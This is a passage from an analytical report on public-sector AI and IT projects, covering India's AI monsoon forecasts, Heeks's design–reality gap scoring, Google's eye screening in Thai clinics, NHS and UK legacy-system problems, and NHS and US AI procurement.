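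Leaving some things open at the start also makes sense. The ministry could not have written a good specification for farm-level forecasts in 2019 if nobody there had ever used such forecasts. Requiring a full budget and a permanent owner before any trial would rule out many cheap experiments.

ICTworks, a blog about technology in development aid, takes a harder line and urges donors to stop funding pilots of comprehensive farm-advice platforms that lack a clear path to government integration, and to support AI for specific, valuable decisions instead. The first recommendation, applied strictly, would probably have stopped the 2018 project and perhaps the 2019 one. That seems too strict for a free one-season trial. The second is good advice, because the 2018 project was so broad that it was almost impossible to judge.

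A cheap trial has lasting benefits only if someone records what happened. Farmers who act on a bad forecast pay for it themselves, so even a free trial has costs that appear in no budget. Either agreement could have named an official, one question to answer and a date for publishing the answer in perhaps half an extra page.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 the same ministry sent weekly forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. That program is the best available comparison for the 2019 pilot because both used AI to give farmers local weather information.

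The forecasts predicted only when continuous rain would start locally. A farmer who sows after the first showers may lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The public forecast available several weeks ahead covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, which is a poor guide to when the rain will reach other regions.

By 2025 the programme's backers had evidence that farmers would act on a local forecast. An earlier University of Chicago experiment had shared a local forecast with about 250 villages. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the university group that worked with the ministry, reports that farmers in Telangana who had a month's notice adjusted their spending on planting, which saved them money and averted losses. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot that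 sent forecasts of total seasonal rainfall by text message to 8.6 million farmers in five states.

### Choosing and testing the forecast

The team then had to choose a model. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken et al., 2026) compared six AI models and one conventional physics-based model with Indian rain-gauge records. Those records begin long before the training data of most of the AI models, so the researchers could test the open models on the seasons from 1965 to 1978. They also started forecasts on fixed dates twice a week from May, instead of a few days before the known arrival of the rain, so that false alarms would show up.

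In central India, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most of the models came about two days closer to the true date than the historical average did. For forecasts 16 to 30 days ahead, most did no better than the average. The University of Chicago's announcement of the programme, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, says that the two chosen models consistently outperformed the others. Masiwal and colleagues write more cautiously that no model was best on every measure and in every region, and that there were too few seasons for a definitive ranking.

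The researchers rejected one model because they could not run it quickly on current data, and another because it sometimes predicted a summer with no monsoon at all. A third did well but was too slow to test on enough past seasons. They kept Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation.

They had to meet an unusually demanding standard. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that forecasters often judge their forecasts against historical arrival dates, although farmers also know whether the monsoon has already arrived. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by 26 June can rule out the years in which it came earlier,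 about four fifths of the record. The chance for the coming week is then 9% divided by the remaining fifth or so, or 42%.

The researchers decided to send out only forecasts that could beat this better-informed farmer. The AI models on their own failed that test more than a week ahead, so the team combined them with the historical statistics, and the blend passed. They scored it partly with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. At one week ahead, the blend did about 15% better than the informed farmer over the 2000 to 2024 seasons, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks. Some of those seasons overlap with the AI models' training data, which could make the result look better than it should. On the older seasons, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks.

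Farmers in focus groups mostly did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the researchers changed the forecast so that it no longer counted any onset before the monsoon had reached Kerala. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that advises smallholders, tested several rounds of message wording with farmers. The forecasts gave probabilities because the right response varies from farm to farm. A family with no savings might not plant if there is a 30% risk that the first rains will fail, while a neighbour with a salaried relative might accept that risk.

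### The 2025 season

The 2025 monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. The blended forecast predicted the pause. According to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), hosted by the University of Chicago, farmers had received no other forecast of it.

Aitken and colleagues report that the blend's Brier score that year was about 20% better than the calendar's. The calendar is the weaker baseline and did especially badly in such an odd year, but the blend also beat the informed farmer. The forecasts covered 28 areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across, but in seven of them the rains that matter to farmers had begun before any message went out.

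There is less evidence on what farmers did. AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) reports a minister's written reply to parliament, which cited telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. The surveys found that between 31% and 52% of farmers had changed their planting decisions, including when to sow and which crops to plant. The reply gives no figure for farmers without the forecast, some of whom would also have changed their plans in such an unusual season.

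Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are nevertheless the right thing to measure. A cautious farmer who is warned of a dry spell may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. An evaluator who looked only at that year's harvest would wrongly conclude that the forecast had done harm. This is a good reason to distrust claims based on one season's yields, such as the Telangana figures, but evaluators still need a comparison group.

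### What it cost and who took it over

The ministry already had a text-message service for farmers, so each additional recipient cost very little. The Innovation Commission puts the cost of sending the forecasts at under half a US cent per farmer, or less than $190,000 for all 38 million. That estimate excludes research, message testing and staff. AIM for Scale, an initiative with money from the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, paid for part of the effort.

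The economist Michael Kremer estimates that farmers probably gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Kremer co-directs the forecasting initiative and co-founded Precision Development, so he is not neutral. Still, the claim is less extravagant than it sounds, because if it counts only the cost of sending messages, farmers would need to gain an average of only about 50 cents each.

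In the March 2026 reply, the minister still called the 2025 programme a pilot, despite its size. The government planned to build the forecasts into a national system, using its own weather and space agencies. The programme now belongs to the India Meteorological Department, whose permanent job is forecasting the weather. In May 2026 the department launched a version that covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that this version issues a forecast every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, and that the ministry worked on it with the department.

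The new system combines AI with existing physics-based models, so it differs from the 2025 blend in more than ownership, and the earlier test results may not apply to it. The minister who launched it said its error was around four days. That figure means little without the forecast's lead time and the error of a well-informed farmer over the same blocks.

### Why one reached scale

The 2025 programme differed from the 2019 pilot most clearly in how the ministry and its partners prepared. They had a single question, a test that the AI could fail, an existing way to reach farmers and, within a year, an agency to take over. A large technology company's involvement does not explain the difference in results, because Google built one of the two AI models used in 2025. However, Google had released that model, NeuralGCM, openly, so the ministry could use it without negotiating a price. Outside generosity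 does not explain the difference either, since both projects relied on it.

The monsoon programme succeeded partly because its problem was easier than predicting yields. India has more than a century of rain-gauge records, each forecast can be checked against that year's monsoon, and one message can serve everyone across a wide area. AI weather models good enough to help did not appear until around 2022, so nobody could have run this programme when IBM signed its agreements. Predicting yields requires data on what farmers planted and harvested, and Haque had described much of the farm data in 2018 as scattered. Even with a budget, a pass mark and a committed owner, the IBM project could have failed for lack of data.

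## Systems that do not fit the offices and clinics that get them

The researchers behind India's monsoon forecasts changed their product after farmers told them that early rain did not count as the monsoon. Many government systems never get such a correction, so their designers' mistaken assumptions reach the users. Heeks (2003) argued in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* that a project's success depends largely on how small its design–reality gap is, meaning the difference between what the system assumes about its users and setting and what is true of them.

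This idea is close to common sense, but Heeks made it more useful by dividing the gap into seven parts that an official can check one at a time, and by giving each a numerical score.

### Seven gaps and one score

In Heeks's list, information means the data a system needs, compared with the data people can supply and use. The Bangladesh police set up an online service for reporting incidents, but they could start an investigation only if the report carried a valid digital signature, which citizens could not provide. Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021) collected this case and many others from published research in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*. Technology means equipment and networks. In *GAP Analysis of E-Government Implementation in Indonesia*, Gusman and Kusuma (2023) found staff in Kampar district running a local finance system over a mobile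 hotspot because their office had no local network.

Processes are the steps people follow in their work. The designers of an information system for a fisheries ministry in East Africa assumed that officials made decisions in a structured way, but the decisions were personal and sometimes political, and officials ignored the system's output. Management systems and structures are the routines and reporting lines that an information system relies on. The ministry had none that could support the strategic planning the system's designers had in mind.

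Objectives and values are what the people involved want. Heeks calls this the key dimension because culture and politics act through it. A municipal government in Southern Africa introduced a land-licensing system that nobody ever used, largely because it threatened powerful groups who exploited licensing for their own gain. Staffing and skills covers the number of staff and their abilities. Kampar's finance system required staff with computing degrees, and the office had none. Heeks's remaining category, other resources, is mostly time and money. The South African municipality of eThekwini began a new revenue system in 2003, finished it in 2016 and overran its budget by 666%.

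Heeks (2003), in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, turned the list into a step-by-step guide for finding and reducing risk. An assessor gives each dimension a score from 0, where design and reality match, to 10, where they are as far apart as they could be. The seven scores add up to a total out of 70, which falls into one of five bands:

| Total score | Likely outcome if nobody narrows the gaps |
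|---|---|
| 57–70 | Almost certain failure |
| 43–56 | Probable failure |
| 29–42 | Possible total failure, or quite likely a partial one |
| 15–28 | Risk of partial failure |
| 0–14 | Probable success |

Gusman and Kusuma gave Kampar's finance system 22 points and concluded that it risked partial failure. They scored information at 5 and staffing and skills at 4. They scored other resources at 1 because the local government was strongly committed to the system, and gave the remaining four dimensions 3 each.

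The scores depend heavily on who assigns them. The assessors wrote that the information in use did not differ significantly from the design, yet they gave information the highest score of the seven, apparently because the public had so little access to it. Another assessor could have given it a 2 for the same facts, or counted public access under objectives and values.

Adding up the scores can hide a single large gap. A clinic with no electricity might score 10 on technology and 0 on everything else, and that total would put its new computer system in the band for probable success. The sum also gives every dimension equal weight, although Heeks thinks objectives and values matter most. An assessor who looked at the largest gap before the total would avoid the first problem and some of the second.

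A system that matched its surroundings exactly would score zero, but Heeks points out that it would also change nothing, and governments buy systems to change something. More change can bring more benefit but also more risk. He cites a survey of World Bank computer projects in African governments, which found that the ambitious or complex ones were the most likely to fail. A low total may therefore mean that a system is well designed or that it hardly does anything.

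### Three ways to get a wide gap

In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks identifies three kinds of project that are especially likely to have wide gaps between a system's design and local conditions. One is a project that uses a design from another country. Ghana's customs service automated its records with a system from the United Nations trade and development body in Geneva. Some Ghanaians educated in the West helped develop it, but it was designed for a culture of compliance that did not exist in Ghana. Only a tiny minority of the service's departments used it, and tax evasion and fraud continued.

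A system's economics can also change from one country to another. In his paper on Africa, Heeks estimated that average public-sector wages there were a tenth or less of those in the West, while computing cost two to three times as much. Relative to a clerk's wage, a computer therefore cost at least twenty times as much as it did in the West. A system that paid for itself in London by replacing clerks would have lost money in Accra, even if it worked perfectly. These figures are more than two decades old, but the same calculation applies to any AI tool whose vendor justifies its price by the staff time it saves in a rich country.

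A second risky kind of project moves a private-sector design into a public office. Companies and governments often do similar tasks for different reasons, so software written for one may leave out records the other needs. The third kind has what Heeks calls a hard–soft gap. Engineers design for a rational, orderly organisation, but the real one runs on habit, personal loyalty and politics, as in the fisheries ministry.

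A project can belong to more than one of these types. Country gaps also don't only affect poor countries buying from rich ones. Heeks warns that a system designed for New Delhi probably won't suit Johannesburg. Watson for Oncology had a country gap in Denmark, where doctors thought its advice leaned too heavily on American studies.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it each year, but the country has about 4.5 million of them and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take ten weeks. Google had developed software that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, according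 to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

The tests beforehand were encouraging. When Google announced its programme with Rajavithi, a state hospital in Bangkok, the South China Morning Post reported that a joint study had found the software 95% accurate, against 74% for opticians or eye doctors. Google's researchers and Thai doctors also checked the software against 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. But they used only photographs clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen to unclear ones.

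Google then sent researchers to watch the system in use, which vendors seldom do. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The visits took place over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

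Google's software for diabetic retinopathy screening rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in Thai clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a certain standard, a reasonable precaution when a missed case can lead to loss of sight. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and many pictures came out blurred or partly dark. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, puts the rejection rate in Thailand at 8% to 39%, a range that probably reflects how much conditions varied between clinics.

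Patients whose pictures the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Some nurses believed that the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and that the trip was pointless, and they spent time retaking or editing the pictures. The software also ran on distant servers, so the clinic had to upload every picture over its internet connection. One nurse said of patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m., "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

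Beede also reports that the software could help nurses identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. This mattered because the nurses had been making the first assessment themselves, and Beede and colleagues found that their skill at this varied, though most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. One nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own became, in Beede's word, "unstoppable" with the tool.

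Neither Google nor the ministry appears to have scored the project on Heeks's scale. An outsider working from the published accounts might score it like this:

| Dimension | What the design assumed | What the clinics had | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sharp pictures, like the training scans | Many blurred or dark pictures | 7 |
| Technology | A quick connection to remote servers | Slow internet in several clinics | 5 |
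| Processes | A result during the visit | Long queues, retaken pictures, second appointments | 6 |
| Objectives and values | Refusing a doubtful picture is the safe choice | Nurses and patients also wanted to avoid needless trips | 3 |
| Staffing and skills | Nurses who can take a good picture | Experienced nurses with little time per patient | 3 |
| Management systems and structures | Somewhere to refer patients the software can't assess | A referral route with too few specialists | 3 |
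| Other resources | Patients who can come back another day | Patients who could not easily travel or miss work | 4 |

The total is 31, which falls in the band where a partial failure is quite likely. But an assessor who scored any three dimensions one point lower would get 28 and a milder forecast. The individual scores are more informative than the total. The largest gap is in information, and making the software more accurate on clear pictures would not have closed it.

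Google's team closed part of the process gap by changing the study's rules. Under the new rules, Beede reports, eye specialists would review each ungradable picture alongside the patient's medical records, and the patient would no longer be sent automatically to an ophthalmologist. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey and a worrying false alarm. It took some of the specialists' time but required no new cameras, faster internet or retrained software. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the software to cope with imperfect pictures.

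The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the software's performance, probably the one in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. That study covered 7,651 patients screened at Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, almost exactly what Google had announced at the start. An evaluation of accuracy alone would have counted this as a success and left out most of the nurses' complaints. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or images the software could not grade. Regional specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study could not show how much of their time the software would save in routine use.

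Google continued the project and, nearly a decade after the research began, licensed the software to organisations in India and Thailand, according to Hagen's *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. Google and its Thai partner, Perceptra, announced that they would offer screening to one million underserved people in Thailand. At about the same time, Google counted more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reported these as 600,000 patients, which may overstate the number of people because those with diabetes need repeated checks.

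The project has therefore continued past its trial, unlike most of the systems in Heeks's cases. But the million is a promise and the 600,000 is a worldwide total, so neither number measures how widely the software is used across Thai public clinics.

### England's health service and Johannesburg's council

England's National Programme for IT was a far larger mismatch. In an April 2007 University of Manchester briefing, Heeks classed it as a partial failure and reported that suppliers had installed 10% of the hospital administration systems due by then and none of the clinical record systems. Heeks also reported that new hospital booking systems had raised costs and lengthened referral times, and that the programme had lost patient data, including children's vaccination records.

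The suppliers used software written for American hospitals, which have to bill for care, and it could not produce the data that managers in the National Health Service (NHS) depended on. This was both a country gap and a private–public gap, and it would score high for information on Heeks's scale. Management structures did not fit either, because the programme made hospitals accept standard products from monopoly suppliers. The programme centred on a national system of patient records, but the government had no evidence that anyone needed to open a record from anywhere in the country. One insider called the consultation with staff "a sham".

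The programme was also rushed. Ministers conceived it in 2002 and wanted results before the next election, and the government signed its massive contracts in under a year, when the industry average was 27 months. Heeks took much of this from a 2007 investigation in Private Eye, a British satirical and investigative magazine that was hostile to the programme. The installation figures are harder to dispute than the anonymous quotations, and they support his verdict as of 2007, but they don't cover systems that arrived later.

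Johannesburg's metropolitan council had more success with a much smaller project, an intranet (an internal website) for its councillors and officials. Heeks describes narrow gaps on five of the seven dimensions. The intranet carried the information its users wanted, ran mainly on equipment the council already had, and was within its developers' abilities. The council built it cheaply and in stages, without a tight deadline. The intranet also served senior councillors' and officials' political ambitions, some of them personal, which won their support. The council became more open and inclusive in its work, and later extended the intranet to local community leaders.

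The evidence for this outcome is thin. Heeks relies on a single published account and does not report how many people used the intranet or when anyone last checked that it was still running. The extension is the most convincing evidence, because organisations seldom extend a system that nobody uses.

The comparison fits the model, but it fits other explanations equally well. The English programme was enormous, rushed and centrally run, while the Johannesburg project was small, cheap and local. Simply expecting big projects to fail and small ones to succeed would have predicted both outcomes, without any reference to the design–reality gap.

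### Whether the score predicts anything

Most uses of the model are retrospective. Heeks tested it on six cases from South Asia, Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East, and drew up profiles of failure and success from them. Hawari and Heeks, in *Explaining ERP Failure in Developing Countries*, applied it to a Jordanian organisation's partly failed attempt to install enterprise resource planning software, which runs a whole organisation's finances, staffing and purchasing. People who know that a project failed will look for gaps and find them, since every project has some, and they are likely to score a gap higher than they would have before the failure.

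The 2021 review by Nyansiro and colleagues is the broadest study of this kind. They identified 18 general causes of failure, such as poor project planning, from 64 articles and reports on the success or failure of e-government projects. They then traced these to 181 root causes, which they sorted into Heeks's seven dimensions. Management systems and structures had the most root causes, with 46, followed by processes with 28 and technology with 26.

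Nyansiro and colleagues sorted every root cause under one of the seven dimensions, so their finding that projects fail for reasons in all seven reflects their sorting more than the projects. The counts also measure how many different causes researchers have written about, so a dimension with a single, very common cause would count as 1. The review offers some support for Heeks's view that equipment is rarely the whole problem, since only 26 of the 181 causes fall under technology. It can't show that a high score predicts failure, because the reviewers scored no projects and did not compare the gaps in failures with those in successes.

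Heeks's 2003 scoring paper ends with a use of the model that comes closer to a forecast. In a project at an epidemiology service, the approach helped to reduce risk during the work, and Heeks counts the project as a relative success. This is encouraging, but it is one case chosen by the model's inventor, and nobody can know how the project would have gone without the model.

The other use was in an Ethiopian city that had partly introduced a computer system for land records. Lessa, Negash and Belachew, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, assessed the project while it was still under way. Staff could find land information faster than before, but some officials still bypassed the system for personal gain. Evidence from four groups with a stake in the project showed that the serious gaps were in management, staffing, and objectives and values, with less wrong in the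 system itself. The researchers used these findings to draw up an action plan, which shows that the method can produce specific advice in time for someone to act on it. It would take a return visit to learn whether the advice worked.

To test the scores fairly, two people would independently score thirty projects before launch, seal the results, and compare them with what had happened three years later. The scores would also have to be more accurate than simply predicting failure or partial failure for every project, which would be right most of the time if Heeks's own rough estimate of failure rates is anywhere near right. This is harder because any score from 15 to 42 points allows for a partial failure, the most common outcome in his estimate.

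Some researchers object to the model itself. *Assessment of e-government projects*, which deals with large Indian systems, finds gap analysis useful but inadequate for systems that complex, and recommends also examining the different groups that supply a service and those that demand it. Heeks came to a related view, writing with Stanforth that most models of e-government success and failure lack a sense of the politics between the groups involved. His objectives and values dimension leaves room for politics, but a score from 0 to 10 can't show who opposes a system, how much power they have, or what might win them over.

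A system's fit can also change during a project. MD Anderson's cancer adviser could read the hospital's records until the hospital changed its records system, so a score from the start of the project would have missed the gap that did the most damage. Heeks advises revisiting users' expectations as the work goes on, which in practice means scoring the fit again whenever the office, the law or the software changes.

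He also acknowledged the limits of good advice. In his briefing on the NHS programme, he argued that any e-government manager could easily have listed its mistakes, and that ministers' timetables had overridden what everyone knew. If so, the managers would have learned nothing new from a score of 60. The score might still have helped if it had been public and someone outside the programme could have delayed the contracts until it fell.

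The model is unproven as a forecast, but using it as a checklist takes little time or money, and the Thai trial suggests doing so before launch. A few days of testing in several clinics, with a camera and a way to measure internet speed, would have uncovered the poor light and slow connections. If the ministry had also counted how many of its past photographs were too poor to grade, it would have had a rough rejection rate before any patient had to make a second trip.

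## Old computer systems, scarce experts and slow contracts

A tool that suits its users still has to fit in with the rest of the government, but an agency can put off most of that work during a pilot. Suppose the forty branches of the hypothetical pensions office receive 3,000 letters a day, and a clerk needs three minutes to copy a pensioner's details from the old records system into the new tool. The copying would occupy one clerk in the two trial branches, which would handle about 150 letters a day, but twenty clerks across all forty branches. That might use up all the time the tool saved. The office would therefore have to link the tool to the old system, and its engineers would have to repair the link whenever either side changed.

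A trial can avoid other work too. Staff can pick out a few thousand clean records or correct them by hand, but a routine service has to handle every record in the database, including duplicates and addresses that are decades out of date. Security officials may allow a short test on limited data under conditions they would not accept for a permanent link to every pensioner's file. A short trial in two branches also needs little training and, if the vendor lends the tool, no purchase contract.

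Putting this work off is often sensible, because an office that builds the link first wastes its money if the tool proves useless. But the office can still estimate the cost of the link, the approvals and the training during the trial.

### Britain's old systems

The Committee of Public Accounts' March 2025 report found few examples of AI in use at scale. It also looked at the systems that any new tool would have to connect to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy systems in 2024. The government had promised a repair plan for each of the 72 highest-risk ones, but by early 2025, 21 still had no funding for the work.

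Finding the money once is not enough. The department told the committee that money for old systems had too often been spent on other things. Part of the reason may be that a minister who pays for a repaired database has little to show the public. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) adds that the government's data on its digital spending is too poor for it to make informed decisions or hold anyone to account.

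Staff are also scarce. In the National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 70% said that difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI, and 62% said the same of access to good data. These answers reflect officials' concerns and do not measure how many projects stopped for either reason. The recruitment figures are stronger evidence. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Technical architects, who design how systems fit together, are among the people an office needs to connect a new tool to an old database. They earned 35% less in government than in the private sector, a difference of about £30,000 a year.

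The committee asked the department for plans on all this, and set a limit of six months for those on old systems and data. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of what the department's top civil servant wrote to the committee that May, shows how far the dates had moved:

| What the committee wanted | Earlier date | Date given in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure the cost of old systems and of not fixing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
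| Tracking of the money meant for repairs | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| A framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Reporting on digital progress, and digital experts on boards | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| An account of how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Sent 11 May 2026 |

Some of the delay had a good reason. The tracking deadline had already slipped once, to May, and PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) attributed that to a more ambitious plan to ensure departments spent repair money on repairs. Other delays came from the shortage the committee had complained about. According to the Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems*, collection of better data on old systems moved from June to autumn 2026 because the team responsible was "not fully in place" when the government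 set the first date.

The skills plan arrived only two months late, but the committee wrote back in June asking for more. In reply, Mian (2026), the department's permanent secretary, repeated the aim of raising digital specialists from about 5% of the civil service now to 10% by 2030. The private sector's range is 8% to 12%. Mian also wrote that the department did "not have clear AI demand forecasts", so it is unclear whether 10% would be enough.

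The committee and the department also disagreed about whether the department could say which old systems to fix first. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the department argued that its data came from 2024, left out the health service, the police and local councils, and measured how decrepit a system was, which is a poor guide to how much staff time it wastes. The committee thought the department had enough information to begin (Beyond the Vote, 2026). The department had already picked out 72 systems by risk and could have started with those, even if some turned out to waste very little time.

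The same letter contains the most hopeful evidence on old systems. In a trial run by the department, engineers at the environment ministry used AI tools to repair old code and finished nine months of work in four weeks. The ministry then continued without the department's help and started its own programme, and the department extended the trial to four more organisations. The nine months must be an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Even after the code is repaired, the data still needs cleaning and someone still has to decide who may see it. But if other ministries work at anything like this speed, the repairs could cost much less than the government has assumed.

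In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that it was unclear where the Government Digital Service would go. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity for it. So the officials who had promised results for the autumn had to deliver them during a reorganisation.

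### Four AI tools closed in 2026

A few months before its abolition, the department had ended some of its own AI pilots. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports a letter in which the digital minister, Ian Murray, called replacing outdated systems "our most urgent task". The department closed Redbox, which summarised policy papers and helped prepare briefings, and Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debate. It also closed Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. It kept Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

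In some ways this is how a pilot should end, with a minister making a decision, giving reasons in public and promising to share the findings with other departments. Murray's other reason was that more modern and widely available products had overtaken several of the tools. That is easy to believe of Redbox, since any general-purpose chatbot can summarise a document, but less obvious for Caddy and Medguard, which served particular groups of advisers and pharmacists. The letter called all four tools "internal", although Caddy and Medguard were for people outside the civil service.

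Murray wrote that the closures would free expert teams for problems in areas such as social housing and education. The department therefore needed the same specialists for new tools, old systems and public services at once, and had too few of them. It also paused a strategy meant to guide officials on when to build software and when to buy it, and worked on renegotiating large technology contracts instead.

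### AI for chest scans in 66 hospital trusts

The best record of what happens between choosing an AI tool and using it comes from the English health service. In 2023 NHS England set aside £21 million to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run its general hospitals. The software flags urgent scans and marks possible signs of cancer and other conditions. A doctor or radiographer has to assess each scan before looking at the software's findings.

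In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed the programme from March to September 2024. The team, led from University College London, interviewed 51 people, sat in on 57 meetings and training sessions, and read 166 documents. The study covered 10 of the 12 regional networks through which the trusts bought the software. One of the two missing networks was having too much trouble to make time for researchers, so the study may understate the difficulties.

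The programme began in July 2023, and its leaders expected contracts by November and the first hospitals to start in December. In the three networks that the researchers studied most closely, the contracts came in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. The programme's first hospitals started using the software in May 2024. It was running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

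Problems began with the choice of supplier. Each network received between four and nine bids, some with so much technical paperwork that panel members risked missing important details. Several members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Bidders had done little to adapt their plans to local conditions. Their diagrams of how the software would connect did not match the hospitals' computer systems, although the networks had described those systems. Some panel members thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped them decide.

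Sixteen suppliers bid in the networks studied, and only two won contracts. Losing companies asked for feedback, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges, which many health service staff had never dealt with. The networks could not sign contracts for their member trusts. In some networks, one trust signed and the others agreed to adopt its contract, while in others each trust signed its own, which added several weeks.

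Engineers then had to connect the AI to each hospital's systems for storing images and managing radiology work. Trusts had bought these systems from different suppliers over the years, so engineers often had to repeat the job at every trust. One network had already moved its trusts onto common systems and could do much of the work once. Another decided to standardise as part of the AI programme, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install.

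Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection approvals, and many could not or would not accept another trust's forms. Some approval committees met so rarely that projects had to wait for the next meeting. One trust got round this by having its clinical safety officer go through the hazard documents in an extended project meeting. Training raised an unexpected problem at one hospital, which could not restrict the tool to trained staff because its diagnostic system did not set access person by person. Instead, it kept a written log of who had done the course. Its staff thought a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people come and go.

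These obstacles had little to do with how well the software read scans. The study found that dedicated project managers made an important difference, as did experienced clinicians who knew how to work with the local committees. Where there was no project manager, hospital staff did the work on top of their normal jobs. The project also looked late partly because the original plan allowed about four months to choose suppliers and sign contracts across dozens of independent organisations. Against a more realistic timetable, reaching two thirds of the trusts within two years might have looked respectable.

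The delays also left the programme without some of the evidence it needed. NHS England released money only to networks that had supplied figures from before the AI arrived, a sensible rule that many struggled to meet because the figures sat in several unconnected databases. Eight of 11 networks had submitted them, according to a second report from the project, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had also meant to study the software in daily use, but too few hospitals had started in time, so they had to leave this for a second phase.

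According to *AI rollout targets faster lung cancer diagnosis*, the government has since announced another £20 million for chest X-ray tools, which it says half of England's trusts already use. It says they have given more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. But a randomised trial in five trusts, reported in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, found that patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner when AI moved abnormal X-rays up the queue. The trial changed only the order of the queue, so hospitals that also speed up follow-up scans might do better.

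### Thirteen purchases by American agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, studied the same stage from the buyer's side. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases of AI: four each at the defence and homeland security departments, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the 13 purchases for variety, from airport face-matching to software that detects seizures, so the results cannot be generalised to other federal purchases.

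Officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department told GAO that they lacked technical experts and that normal purchasing was too slow for AI. Specific cases are better evidence than this agreement, because the auditors kept the problems that most of the five had raised and then checked that all five had them, and few agencies would deny being short of data scientists. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a vendor because too few people on the team understood the technology. At the federal cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed work on a tool for detecting unusual network activity.

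These shortages cause problems early. An agency that cannot write good selection criteria will probably also write a weak contract, and by the time it hires an expert, the contract has usually already set what the vendor must deliver. Officials on Maven, a military image-analysis programme, told GAO that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the early contracts had not set clear requirements.

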